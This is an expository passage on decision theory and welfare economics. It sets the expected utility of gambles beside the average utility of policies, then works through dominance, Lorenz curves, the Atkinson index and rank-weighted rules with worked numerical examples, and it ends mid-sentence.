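# Choice under uncertainty and social welfare: the analogy between states and persons, and its limits

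## What corresponds to what when gambles are set beside policies?

Decision theory studies how a person should choose when the outcomes of the options are uncertain. Welfare economics and the philosophy of fair distribution study how to compare arrangements that leave some people better off than others. Decision theory shares much of its mathematics with these fields. Evaluating a gamble means combining its outcomes across possible states of the world, much as evaluating a policy means combining its outcomes across people. Because of this similarity, economists and philosophers have carried theorems, ranking rules and moral arguments between the fields, but they disagree about how much of this borrowing it can justify.

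### A gamble and its expected utility

A state is one complete way the world might turn out, and exactly one state occurs. A gamble is any option that gives an outcome in each state, whether or not the probabilities are known, so taking a job and buying a lottery ticket are both gambles. The chooser is the individual who picks among gambles for himself or herself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella and thinks the probability of rain is 0.6. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good the walker considers it: 5 for staying dry but carrying an umbrella, 0 for getting wet, and 10 for staying dry with free hands. An option's expected utility is the average of its utilities in the different states, each weighted by the state's probability. Taking the umbrella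 yields 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

The choice depends on more than the order of those three numbers. Suppose the utilities are 4, 2 and 8 instead. Having free hands is still the best outcome and getting soaked the worst, but taking the umbrella now yields 4 and leaving it yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. Expected utility therefore needs a scale on which the sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful. Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern for their 1944 work, is such a scale. Its expected value represents a person's preferences among gambles, and only its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Whether it also measures well-being, meaning how well the person's life goes, is contested.

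### A policy and its average utility

A policy gives an outcome to each person in a population, and a planner chooses the policy. A health service deciding which drugs to fund is close to being a planner, but many planners in the literature are imagined by economists to work out which policy would be best. An outcome's population share is the fraction of people who receive it. Average utility is the sum of everyone's utilities divided by the number of people or, equivalently, the average of the utility levels weighted by their population shares. Utilitarians rank policies by average or total utility, which give the same ranking when population size is fixed.

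The economists Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, write that a planner's population plays the role that the state space, the set of all possible states, plays for a person choosing under uncertainty. They consider the two settings profoundly different in substance but mathematically similar. The elements of the two settings correspond as follows.

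| | Chooser | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Picks among | gambles | policies |
| Each position is | a state | a person |
| Each position holds | the outcome in that state | the outcome for that person |
| Weight of a position | probability of the state | share of the population |
| Averaging rule | expected utility | average utility |
| Option without spread | the same outcome for certain | the same outcome for everyone |
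| Dislike of spread | risk aversion | inequality aversion |
| Better position by position | statewise dominance | Pareto dominance |
| Better rank by rank | first-order stochastic dominance | rank dominance |

The match is exact because a state and a person are, formally, the same kind of object. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, describes a decision under uncertainty with a function $w(c,s)$, the welfare that action $c$ yields in state $s$. Hold the state still and let the action vary, and what remains is a list of numbers, one for each action. For the walker, rain is the list "5 for taking, 0 for leaving" and dry weather is the list "5 for taking, 10 for leaving". A person $j$ with utility function $u_j(c)$ contributes a list of just this form. Put probabilities $\pi(s)$ on the states, or count heads in a population of $n$ people, and every action acquires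 a distribution of utility:

$$F_c(t)=\sum_{s:\,w(c,s)\le t}\pi(s)\qquad\text{or}\qquad F_c(t)=\frac{\#\{j:\,u_j(c)\le t\}}{n}.$$

$F_c(t)$ is the probability of getting utility $t$ or less from a gamble, or the fraction of people with utility $t$ or less under a policy. Any rule that uses only this distribution can apply to either problem.

The umbrella example carries over to policies with little change. Suppose a town council must decide whether to make every resident carry an umbrella. Six residents in ten live on the rainy side of a hill and have utility 5 with the umbrella and 0 without it. The other four live on the dry side and have utility 5 with it and 10 without it. Average utility is 5 under the umbrella rule and 4 without it, which is the same calculation the walker made. The residents here differ in their circumstances, but they could equally differ in their tastes, since a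 utility function reflects both.

An exact correspondence requires strong assumptions about both the chooser and the planner. The chooser must know the welfare of every action in each state and be uncertain only about which state is the true one. Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, studies what happens when this fails, by adding a residual state in which the welfare of each action is unknown. The planner's equivalent is a person whose preferences nobody has measured, which is the normal case. Manski and Mullahy consider learning how preferences vary across the population the main practical obstacle to finding the best policy.

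Averaging across people also requires interpersonal comparisons, which the walker did not need. These are judgements that one person's utility level, gain or loss is larger than another's. If utility only records preferences, then Alice's 10 comes from Alice's preferences and Bob's 10 from Bob's, and no preference covers both, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats such comparisons as a special challenge. Applied economists get round it by convention. In their work on health, Manski and Mullahy assign everyone the same utility $d$ for living $d$ more years in full health and then dying, and place any other health history by asking people which of these benchmarks they would prefer to it. This makes the numbers comparable by stipulation, but does not show that ten healthy years are worth as much to one person as to another.

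### One distribution, two decisions

The philosopher Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, works through an example that has the same numbers on both sides. An employee in a dull, secure job thinks about joining a start-up. With probability 0.2 the company fails and the employee scrapes by in unpleasant, demanding work, at utility 1. With probability 0.5 it does moderately well, and life is solvent but the hours are long and boring, at utility 4. With probability 0.29 it is very successful, for utility 6, and with probability 0.01 it succeeds amazingly, for utility 7. Policy X, meanwhile, leads to a society in which 20 percent of people scrape by, 50 percent have enough money and boring hours, 29 percent are well off and 1 percent are very rich and fulfilled. Buchak assumes that everyone has the same utility function and that the policy involves no risk, so the same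 four utilities apply. The average is one calculation with two readings:

$$0.2(1)+0.5(4)+0.29(6)+0.01(7)=4.01.$$

The current job gives utility 4 for certain, and Policy Y, the alternative to Policy X, gives utility 4 to everyone. A chooser who maximises expected utility joins the start-up, and a planner who maximises average utility picks Policy X.

Policy X's average is only 0.01 above Policy Y's flat 4. Compared with Y, it leaves a fifth of the population 3 units worse off each, a loss of 0.6 per head of the whole population. It gives 2 more units each to 29 percent and 3 more each to 1 percent, a gain of 0.61 per head. If the luckiest 1 percent had utility 6 like the group below them, X and Y would tie. Many people might join the start-up on these odds and still hesitate to impose Policy X, although the arithmetic is identical. Averaging is also only one possible rule. A rule based only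 on the worst position reverses both verdicts, and a rank-weighted rule, which weights each state or person by its place in the order from worst to best, can reverse them too.

### Dominance, and what anonymity adds

Some options can be compared without averaging across states or people. One gamble dominates another statewise if it is at least as good in every state and better in some. The planner's counterpart is the Pareto principle, under which one option is better than another if everyone prefers it, and the two are equally good if everyone is indifferent. In a common stronger form, an option is also better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Both tests compare options state by state or person by person, so it matters which outcome goes to which state or person.

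First-order stochastic dominance ignores which state or person has each utility. One option dominates another if, when the utilities in each are ordered from worst to best, it is at least as good at every rank. Equivalently, for every level $t$, the dominating option has no larger a share of its weight at or below $t$. Most decision theorists accept the principle, which *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) describes as "very plausible and widely accepted", but a minority who prefer certain state-by-state principles reject it.

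Suppose policy A gives three people utilities of (1, 2, 3), and policy B gives the same people, in the same order, (3, 1, 2.5). The first person is better off under B and the other two are worse off, so the Pareto principle does not rank the policies. Ordered from worst to best, however, the utilities are 1, 2, 3 under A and 1, 2.5, 3 under B. B is at least as good at every rank and better in the middle.

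Anonymity, the requirement that only the distribution of utility matters and not who holds which place in it, connects the two tests. By anonymity, B is exactly as good as a reshuffled policy that gives the three people (1, 2.5, 3). By the stronger Pareto principle, that reshuffled policy is better than A, since the second person gains and nobody loses, so B is also better than A. More generally, Manski and Mullahy note that a planner who cares only about the distribution of utility can use stochastic dominance in place of Pareto dominance.

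Anonymity in social welfare has a counterpart in choice under uncertainty. If three states are equally likely, swapping the outcomes between them leaves the chooser's prospects unchanged. This seems almost uncontroversial, because the states matter only through their probabilities. But the same swap between people takes something from one and gives it to another, and indifference to it is a moral position about impartiality.

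Saposnik (1981), in *Rank-dominance in income distributions*, proved that three statements are equivalent: distribution $x$ is at least as high as $y$ at every rank; every welfare function that never falls when incomes rise and ignores who receives which income judges $x$ at least as good as $y$; and the sum of $u(\text{income})$ is at least as large under $x$ for every increasing function $u$. The equivalence with the third statement comes from a theorem about choice under uncertainty that Quirk and Saposnik published in 1962, with people in the place of states. If $x$ had more people than $y$ at or below some income, an evaluator whose $u$ jumps just above that income, and barely moves elsewhere, would favour $y$. So evaluators with increasing $u$ can all judge $x$ at least as good as $y$ only if $x$ is at least as high at every rank. In Saposnik's two-person example, (5, 3) dominates (2,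 4) because 3 exceeds 2 and 5 exceeds 4, even though the second person has less under (5, 3).

Pareto dominance always implies rank dominance, but the converse fails. Saposnik (1983), in *On evaluating income distributions*, showed that if the set of attainable distributions is symmetric, the Pareto-optimal distributions are exactly the ones that no other attainable distribution rank-dominates. Symmetric here means that whenever one distribution is possible, the same distribution with people's places swapped is possible too. Real policy choices seldom have that symmetry. For example, a planner can often help farmers at the expense of miners without having any policy that does the reverse.

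One limit of the analogy is purely mathematical. With infinitely many people, anonymity contradicts the stronger Pareto principle, so *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) replaces anonymity with a weaker requirement of impartiality. Suppose people are numbered by all the integers, including the negative ones, and everyone from number 1 upwards has utility 1 while the rest have 0. If every outcome shifts down by one place, person 0 gains and nobody loses, so the result is better by Pareto. But the shift only reshuffles the outcomes among people, so by anonymity the result is equally good. In a finite population, no reshuffle can make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

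### What a distribution leaves out

If three people again start with utilities (1, 2, 3), a reform that leads to (3, 1, 2.5) and one that leads to (1, 2.5, 3) produce the same distribution. A planner who looks only at distributions therefore cannot tell them apart, even though two people lose under the first and nobody loses under the second.

The omission has practical consequences wherever researchers summarise a policy by a median, as clinical trials often do. Mullahy (2020), in *Discovering Treatment Effectiveness via Median Treatment Effects*, gives an example with three subjects in which lower numbers are better. If the numbers are days to recovery, the first patient would take 3 days under the old treatment and 8 under the new one, the second 15 and 11, and the third 17 and 21. The median recovery time falls by four days, from 15 to 11. But the individual changes are 5 days slower,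 4 days faster and 4 days slower, so the median change is 4 days slower. With means, the two calculations agree, because the difference between the average times and the average of the individual differences both show the new treatment to be 5/3 of a day slower.

Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, make the same distinction and add that the two medians agree if everyone keeps the same rank under both treatments. Mullahy's three patients are a counterexample, because they recover in the same order under both treatments but the two quantities have opposite signs. For the quantities to agree at every rank, the change must also never fall as rank rises, which holds, for instance, when the treatment changes everyone's time by the same amount.

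An ordinary experiment cannot fill the gap either. Each patient gets one treatment, so researchers learn the distribution of outcomes under each treatment but not how the outcomes pair up within persons. The two distributions still determine the average change, but *Limits of Approximating the Median Treatment Effect* (2024) proves that they do not determine the median change without further assumptions. For the three patients, Mullahy calculates that the two distributions alone are compatible with a median change anywhere between 6 days faster and 6 days slower.

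Athey and Imbens argue that a policy maker who will give everybody the same treatment should decide on the two outcome distributions alone, and Manski and Mullahy likewise compare the distributions that each policy produces. In an earlier paper, Mullahy gives the counterargument that decision makers may care how many people a change would hurt, and how badly. The disagreement is about anonymity, the principle that it doesn't matter who gets which outcome. Someone who thinks people have a special complaint against losing what they already have must either reject anonymity or include the loss in each person's utility.

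A chooser who ignores which outcome occurs in which state loses the same kind of information as a planner who ignores which person gets which outcome. In decision theory, the regret of an action in a state is its shortfall from the best action available in that state, a definition that Manski uses for one of the standard alternatives to expected utility. If the three positions are equally likely states and the alternative is (1, 2, 3), choosing (3, 1, 2.5) brings regret of 1 in the second state and 0.5 in the third, whereas choosing (1, 2.5, 3) never brings any, even though the two have the same distribution of outcomes. So the analogy holds up well on this point.

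Two other differences do not appear in the formulas. First, only one state occurs, whereas all the persons exist. If the start-up fails, the employee who lives at utility 1 is the same person who took the risk to get 6 or 7. Under Policy X, a fifth of the population lives at utility 1 while other people live at 6 and 7. Second, the weights are different kinds of quantity. Expected utility theorists often interpret a probability as a degree of belief, and even the list of states depends partly on the decision maker. Manski's *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes the state space as subjective, though not arbitrary. A population share, by contrast, is a proportion that a census could check.

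## Why does the same theorem rank risky gambles and unequal incomes?

Rank dominance leaves many real comparisons undecided, because a policy that raises the bottom of a distribution often lowers the top. Suppose four people have incomes of (10, 20, 30, 40), in thousands a year, and a policy would change these to (15, 20, 30, 35). The lowest rank gains 5 and the highest loses 5, so neither distribution is at least as high at every rank. The same is true if the numbers are the payoffs of two gambles in four equally likely states. Still, most people would call the second list the safer gamble and the more equal distribution. We can rank the two lists if we assume that the evaluator dislikes spread.

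### Two papers in one issue

The *Journal of Economic Theory* published both forms of the theorem in September 1970. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, asked when one gamble is more variable than another. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, asked when one income distribution is more unequal than another. Rothschild and Stiglitz had circulated their work as a discussion paper in 1969. In *Simple Formulae for Optimal Income Taxation and the Measurement of Inequality*, Stiglitz recalls that Atkinson saw a natural way to read their results in terms of the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of total income going to the poorest tenth of the population, the poorest fifth and so on.

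Much of the work on inequality was older. In *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, Dalton (1920) proposed the principle of transfers: moving income from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality, as long as the transfer is smaller than the gap between their incomes. He added that if a series of such transfers could turn one distribution into another with the same total, the second would certainly be less unequal, but he gave no general test for when such a series exists. The mathematicians Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya supplied one in 1934. Gajdos and Weymark (2012) explain in *Introduction to inequality and risk* that the series exists exactly when the second distribution's Lorenz curve is nowhere below the first's.

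### Five equivalent conditions

Let an evaluator attach a value $U(x)$ to each outcome $x$ and rank options by the average

$$W=\sum_i p_i\,U(x_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of a state or the population share with an income. The function $U$ is concave if each extra unit adds no more value than the one before. A chooser with a concave $U$ is risk averse, and never prefers a gamble to its average payoff for certain. A planner with a concave $U$ is inequality averse.

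For two distributions $F$ and $G$ with the same mean, the conditions in the table are equivalent.

| Condition | If the numbers are payoffs | If the numbers are incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Every risk-averse chooser finds $F$ at least as good as $G$ | Every inequality-averse planner finds $F$ at least as good as $G$ |
| Lorenz curve | The worst states, up to any probability, contribute at least as much under $F$ | The poorest people, up to any share of the population, have at least as much under $F$ |
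| Transfers | Moving payoff from better to worse states turns $G$ into $F$ | Transfers from richer to poorer people turn $G$ into $F$ |
| Spreads | Moving probability from the middle to both ends, with the mean fixed, turns $F$ into $G$ | Moving people from the middle to both ends, with the mean fixed, turns $F$ into $G$ |
| Noise | $G$ is $F$ plus a further lottery that adds zero on average at every payoff | $G$ is what results if people with incomes $F$ take part in fair lotteries |

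In the example, $G$ is (10, 20, 30, 40) and $F$ is (15, 20, 30, 35). Both add up to 100. The running totals from the bottom are 10, 30, 60, 100 under $G$ and 15, 35, 65, 100 under $F$, so $F$ has the higher Lorenz curve. A transfer of 5 from the richest person to the poorest turns $G$ into $F$.

Rothschild and Stiglitz allowed every concave function, including ones that fall as income rises, while Atkinson allowed only increasing ones. This difference doesn't affect the ranking when the two distributions have equal means. If every concave function ranks one distribution at least as high as the other, their means must be equal, since $U(x)=x$ and $U(x)=-x$ are both concave.

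### Why each condition leads to the next

Suppose $F$'s Lorenz curve is never below $G$'s, so that when both lists are ordered from worst to best, $F$'s running totals are never below $G$'s. At the lowest rank where the lists differ, $F$ must therefore have the larger entry. Since the full totals match, $F$ must have the smaller entry at some higher rank. Let $k$ be the first rank where $F$'s entry is smaller, and $j$ the nearest rank below $k$ where $F$'s entry is larger. In $G$, we transfer income from rank $k$ to rank $j$ until one of them reaches its level in $F$. The transfer changes nobody's place in the order, $F$'s running totals are still at least as high as $G$'s, and the lists now agree at one or more additional ranks. Repeating this step turns $G$ into $F$ after at most $n-1$ transfers for $n$ people.

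Undoing one of these transfers is a mean-preserving spread, because it moves weight away from the middle in both directions without changing the average. Rothschild and Stiglitz prove their result for gambles with finitely many outcomes by a similar step-by-step construction. For general distributions, their chain of spreads from $F$ can come as close to $G$ as desired but may not reach it exactly. Gajdos and Weymark note that a broader definition of a spread, which Machina and Pratt gave in 1997, makes the equivalence exact.

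A spread is also a form of added noise. Suppose a chooser holds $F$, but the payoff of 15 is replaced by a lottery that pays 10 with probability 5/6 and 40 with probability 1/6, which averages 15. The payoff of 35 is replaced by a lottery that pays 10 with probability 1/6 and 40 with probability 5/6, which averages 35. Overall, 10, 20, 30 and 40 now each have probability 1/4, which is the distribution $G$.

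Those extra lotteries never make a risk-averse chooser better off. With $U(x)=\ln x$, a sure 15 has a value of 2.708, and the lottery that replaces it has an average value of 2.534. Concavity means that the average value of a lottery is never above the value of its average payoff. This holds for every payoff that a lottery replaces, so every concave evaluator finds $F$ at least as good as $G$.

The argument returns to the Lorenz curve by using evaluators who count income only up to a threshold $t$. The function $\min(x,t)$ is concave, so these evaluators must also find $F$ at least as good as $G$. Let $t$ be the $k$-th lowest income in $G$. Then $G$'s total value is the sum of its $k$ lowest incomes plus $t$ for each of the other $n-k$ people. $F$'s total value is at most the sum of its $k$ lowest incomes plus the same $(n-k)t$. Since $F$'s total value is at least as high as $G$'s, its $k$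 lowest incomes must add up to at least as much as $G$'s. In the example, with $k=2$ and $t=20$, the totals are 75 for $F$ and 70 for $G$, and subtracting 40 from each gives the running totals 35 and 30.

The transfers also explain why the ranking does not depend on adding up values person by person. Any anonymous rule that never treats a transfer from richer to poorer as making things worse must rank $F$ at least as high as $G$. This includes rules that weight incomes by rank, as the Gini index does. Stiglitz credits this extension to Dasgupta, Sen and Starrett, along with Rothschild and Stiglitz.

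### Certainty equivalents and the Atkinson index

The theorem can show that $F$ is better but not by how much, so an evaluator who wants to know the amount must choose a particular $U$. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure payoff that the chooser finds as good as the gamble. The planner's counterpart is the equally-distributed equivalent, the income that would be as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. Each is the number $\Xi$ that solves $U(\Xi)=\sum_i p_iU(x_i)$.

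When $U$ is the logarithm, $\Xi$ is the geometric mean, about 22.1 for (10, 20, 30, 40) and 23.7 for (15, 20, 30, 35). So a chooser with this function would trade the riskier gamble, worth 25 on average, for 22.1 for certain. A planner with this function would accept a fall in total income from 100 to about 88.5 if everyone then had the same. The Atkinson index turns this into a fraction of the mean $\mu$:

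$$I=1-\frac{\Xi}{\mu}.$$

This fraction is about 0.115 for the more unequal list and 0.052 for the other. For a gamble, the same fraction is the share of the average payoff the chooser would give up to avoid the risk. Kolm proposed the same construction independently.

Atkinson also wanted the index to stay the same when all incomes rise in proportion. Among increasing concave functions, this leaves only the family

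$$U(x)=\frac{x^{1-\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon}\quad(\varepsilon\ge 0,\ \varepsilon\neq1),\qquad U(x)=\ln x\quad(\varepsilon=1),$$

apart from changes of zero point and unit. For these functions, $-xU''(x)/U'(x)$ equals $\varepsilon$ at every income. Decision theorists call this quantity relative risk aversion, so a planner's inequality-aversion parameter is formally a chooser's constant relative risk aversion. A chooser of this type gives up the same fraction of a gamble's average payoff whether the stakes are in pounds or in thousands of pounds.

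Sattinger (2017), in *Optimal Income Taxes, Transfers and Inequality for an Atkinson-Based Social Welfare Function*, describes a thought experiment for choosing the parameter $\varepsilon$. Suppose some income is lost when the planner transfers it from a richer person to a poorer one. How much can be lost before the transfer stops being worthwhile? For a small transfer from someone with 40 to someone with 10, at least a fraction $(10/40)^{\varepsilon}$ must arrive. Someone buying insurance faces the same question about two equally likely states, with the insurer's costs as the loss.

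| $\varepsilon$ | Part that must arrive | Equivalent of (10, 20, 30, 40) | Index | Equivalent of (15, 20, 30, 35) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 | 23.6 | 0.056 | 24.4 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 22.1 | 0.115 | 23.7 | 0.052 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 19.2 | 0.232 | 22.4 | 0.104 |

Dalton's own measure was the total welfare attainable if incomes were equal, divided by the total actually attained. For logarithmic welfare this is $\ln 25/\ln 22.1$, or about 1.04, but measuring the same incomes in units a hundredth the size lowers it to about 1.02. Dalton knew that such measures fall when all incomes rise in proportion and regarded this as a merit, provided the units compared had the same purchasing power. He also considered the ratio of the arithmetic to the geometric mean, but judged it inferior because proportional changes leave it unaffected. The Atkinson index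 at $\varepsilon=1$ is one minus the inverse of that ratio.

Stiglitz points out that the index measures what a planner would pay to remove all inequality, while real policies remove a little at a time. Suppose the government takes 1 percent of every income, loses some of the money in the process, and shares out the rest equally. With logarithmic $U$ and incomes of (10, 20, 30, 40), this is worthwhile as long as less than 23 percent of the money collected is lost, twice the 11.5 percent for full equality. Likewise, the chooser would pay proportionally more to remove the first slice of a gamble than to remove all of it.

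Later economists have mixed the vocabularies of risk and inequality. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) calls the planner's number an egalitarian certainty equivalent, and Fleurbaey's *Assessing risky social situations* (2009) uses the expected value of equally-distributed equivalents to judge policies with uncertain results.

### Unequal means and crossing curves

Few policies leave average income unchanged. The generalised Lorenz curve allows for changes in the average by multiplying the ordinary curve by the mean, so we compare running totals per head instead of shares. If $F$'s generalised curve is nowhere below $G$'s, every evaluator with an increasing concave $U$ finds $F$ at least as good as $G$, and the converse also holds.

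For example, compare the incomes (10, 20, 30, 40) with (11, 19, 34, 56). The running totals are 10, 30, 60 and 100 for the first distribution and 11, 30, 64 and 120 for the second, so the second is at least as high throughout. There is no rank dominance, because the second-lowest income falls from 20 to 19. The second distribution is also more unequal by the ordinary Lorenz curve, since the poorer half has 25 percent of all income instead of 30, and the logarithmic Atkinson index rises from 0.115 to 0.163. But every inequality-averse planner who values income finds it at least as good, and its equally-distributed equivalent is 25.1 instead of 22.1. For the same reason, a risk-averse chooser can prefer a riskier gamble with a higher average payoff. *On measuring welfare 'behind a veil of ignorance'* (2012) reports that Shorrocks, using generalised Lorenz curves in 1983, could rank 84 percent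 of the pairs of economies tested.

When the curves cross, evaluators disagree. Let $H$ be (12, 18, 29, 41), which also adds up to 100. Its running totals are 12, 30, 59 and 100, so it is ahead of (10, 20, 30, 40) at the bottom and behind it further up. A planner who counts income only up to 15 prefers $H$ by 57 to 55, and one who counts income up to 30 prefers the original by 90 to 89. Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that two evaluators who disagree in this way always exist when two distributions have the same mean and neither is less risky than the other. Stiglitz does not see this as a gap in the theory, because a change can improve a distribution in one place and worsen it in another.

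Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, ranks any two distributions with the same mean, but its ranking can conflict with what risk-averse people prefer. The list (12, 18, 28, 42) has a higher variance than (10, 20, 30, 40), 129 against 125, yet a chooser with logarithmic utility prefers it. Rothschild and Stiglitz concluded that variance agrees with expected utility in every such comparison only if the utility function is quadratic. Dalton had made a similar objection fifty years earlier. The economist Pigou had argued that a smaller standard deviation of incomes would probably raise total satisfaction, and Dalton replied that the argument was strong only when incomes were already close to the mean.

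One further assumption makes it possible to rank some distributions whose Lorenz curves cross. Going from (10, 20, 30, 40) to $H$ takes a transfer of 2 from the person with 20 to the person with 10, and a transfer of 1 from the person with 30 to the person with 40. Both transfers span a gap of 10. Someone who thinks a given transfer across a given gap matters more among the poor than among the rich will think the first does more good than the second does harm. This assumption means that the slope of $U$ falls more and more slowly as income rises. One distribution dominates another to the third order if every increasing concave $U$ of this kind ranks it at least as high. $H$ dominates (10, 20, 30, 40) to the third order, so the Atkinson index is lower for $H$ at every positive $\varepsilon$. Whitmore published the third-order criterion for gambles in 1970. Atkinson (2008) applied it to crossing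 Lorenz curves in *More on the measurement of inequality*, an article written in 1973.

### What the shared formula leaves open

A chooser's $U$ represents that person's own preferences among gambles, but the planner's $U$ can have a different source. Gajdos and Weymark stress that the planner applies one function to everybody's income and that this function need not be anyone's actual utility function. They add that Atkinson did not require it to be a utility function at all. *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) describes it as a summary of a hypothetical independent judge's value judgements. A judge can therefore consistently use $\varepsilon=2$ for a population in which everyone's relative risk aversion is 1.

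Dalton objected to inequality because it wastes welfare. He compared it to uneven rainfall over a farming region, which is bad only because it reduces the total crop. On this view $U$ measures how much welfare a person gets from an income, and an extra pound does more good to a poorer person. Another planner might think that income produces welfare at a constant rate but that benefits to the badly off count for more. Both planners could use the logarithm and arrive at the same 0.115. A person choosing between gambles could also arrive at it, because the chance of ending up with 10, and having to live with it, weighs heavily on them. The formula is the same in all three cases, so the fact that it fits both settings is no evidence that inequality is bad for the same reason that risk is.

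Some recent work tries to separate the two curves. *What is the public's social welfare function?* (2026) asks survey respondents how much social value they place on an extra unit of life satisfaction for people at levels from 3 to 9. The estimated curve applies to satisfaction itself, separately from the relation between income and satisfaction. A flat curve would mean that an extra unit counts equally at every level, as in Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), 73 percent of participants were more averse to inequality in society than to risk in their own lives, which is hard to explain if the same curve describes both attitudes.

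The theorem also concerns agreement among evaluators, who may not be the people affected. A risk-averse chooser who moves 5 from the best state to the worst has bought fair insurance and is glad of it before the outcome is known. Every inequality-averse planner approves of moving 5 from the richest person to the poorest, but the person whose income drops from 40 to 35 has no reason to.

### A household that links the two attitudes

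Chambers (2012), in *Inequality aversion and risk aversion*, found a setting in which greater inequality aversion does lead to greater risk aversion. The members of a household agree about the probabilities but differ in how much they dislike risk. Their joint income depends on the state, and in each state they can divide it as they like. The household judges a division by each member's certainty equivalent, and combines these with a welfare function that may be more or less averse to inequality. The value of a risky joint income is the welfare from the best way to share it, so the household has its own preferences among gambles. Chambers proved that, of two inequality-averse welfare functions, the more inequality-averse one makes the household more risk averse.

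Suppose a household will receive 20 or 100 with equal probability, and nobody's income can be negative. One member is indifferent to risk, and the other cares only about the worst that can happen. If the household maximises the sum of certainty equivalents, it can let the first member bear all the risk. The sum is then 60, so the gamble is as good as a sure 60. Now suppose the household instead maximises the smaller of the two certainty equivalents. The cautious member's certainty equivalent can be at most 20, because there is only 20 to share in the bad state. A sure income of 40, split equally, would also give each member 20, so the gamble is now worth only 40 to the household. The gamble is worth less because the household now cares more about how the cautious member fares, although neither member's attitude to risk has changed.

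The utilitarian rule, which adds up certainty equivalents, always gives the least risk-averse household. In *When does aggregation reduce risk aversion?*, Chambers and Echenique (2012) identify a family of welfare rules, including this one, under which the household is less risk averse than each of its members. The link between attitudes to risk and inequality also requires the welfare functions to be inequality averse. Chambers gives examples in which the result reverses without that condition. An earlier version, Chambers's 2009 working paper, contains a similar reversal for rules that violate anonymity, such as those that favour a particular member.

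## Which rules for ranking distributions work in both settings?

When two Lorenz curves cross, evaluators who all dislike spread can disagree about which distribution is better. A chooser or planner who must rank every pair of options therefore needs a rule that turns each distribution into one number. Four families of rules appear in both fields: averages, rank-weighted averages, quantiles and worst cases. They differ in how much weight they give to a gain that only some states or people receive.

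The start-up and Policy X share one distribution of utility, which Buchak also describes as a series of gains. Every position has at least 1. Eighty percent of positions have at least 3 more than that, 30 percent have a further 2, and 1 percent have a further 1. Order the utility levels as $u_1<\dots<u_m$, and let $P_i$ be the share of positions, by probability or by head count, that have at least $u_i$. Then a rule can take the form

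$$W=u_1+\sum_{i=2}^{m} r(P_i)\,(u_i-u_{i-1}),$$

where $r(p)$ is the weight of a gain that a share $p$ of positions receives. The function $r$ never falls as $p$ rises, and it runs from $r(0)=0$ to $r(1)=1$. All four families fit this formula with different choices of $r$. An option without spread is worth its own utility whatever $r$ is, so the dull job and Policy Y are always worth 4.

| Rule | $r(p)$ | Value of start-up or Policy X | Compared with a flat 4 |
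|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $p$ | 4.01 | better |
| Rank-weighted towards bad positions | $p^2$ | 3.1001 | worse |
| Rank-weighted towards good positions | $\sqrt p$ | 4.88 | better |
| 0.1-quantile | 1 if $p>0.9$, otherwise 0 | 1 | worse |
| Median | 1 if $p>0.5$, otherwise 0 | 4 | equal |
| 0.9-quantile | 1 if $p>0.1$, otherwise 0 | 6 | better |
| Worst case | 1 if $p=1$, otherwise 0 | 1 | worse |

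The average's verdict is fragile. With $r(p)=p^{1.01}$, which is barely different from averaging, the value is about 3.997, and the flat 4 wins.

### Averages and the sure-thing principle

The main axiom behind expected utility and average utilitarianism is separability, which requires that states or persons unaffected by a choice have no influence on which option is better. For states, this is the sure-thing principle, an axiom in Leonard Savage's theory of expected utility. If two gambles pay the same amount when it snows, the chooser should be able to compare them without knowing that amount.

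To apply separability to persons, suppose a planner can give Ann and Bob utilities of (4, 4) or (2, 8), and Cecil's utility is the same under both options. Separability requires the planner to rank the options the same whether Cecil has 0 or 10. A planner who maximizes average utility always picks (2, 8), because Ann and Bob's utilities then add up to 10 instead of 8, and Cecil adds the same amount to both totals.

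Separability alone does not imply averaging, because a planner who adds up the logarithms of utility also satisfies separability. This planner finds (4, 4) and (2, 8) equally good whatever positive utility Cecil has, since 4 × 4 = 2 × 8. Philosophers call such views prioritarian, meaning that a unit of utility matters more the lower the utility of the person who receives it. To reach the plain average, a planner must also hold that a unit counts the same at every level. A chooser does not need this extra premise, because von Neumann-Morgenstern utility has this property by definition.

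### Rank-weighted averages

John Quiggin and Menahem Yaari published rank-weighted rules for gambles in 1982 and 1987, and Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility in a 2013 book. Yaari's rule weights amounts of money directly, while Quiggin's and Buchak's weight utilities. Buchak explains that Quiggin's weights stand for optimistic or pessimistic beliefs about the probabilities. In Buchak's own theory, the chooser's beliefs are not distorted, and the risk function $r$ represents a separate attitude, which is how far the chooser will accept worse outcomes in bad states in exchange for better outcomes in good ones.

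With $r(p)=p^2$, the employee counts the gain of 3 that comes in 80 percent of states at 0.64 of its size, the gain of 2 that comes in 30 percent at 0.09, and the last gain at 0.0001. The start-up is then worth

$$1+0.64(3)+0.09(2)+0.0001(1)=3.1001.$$

Buchak argues that this can be rational. Knowing how much a person values each outcome, and how likely the person thinks it is, does not settle how to combine the two. Weighting each gain by its probability is one way, and Buchak sees no special reason to prefer it.

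Weymark introduced the planner's counterpart, the generalised Gini rules, in 1981. Order $n$ people from worst off to best off, and give the person in place $k$ the weight

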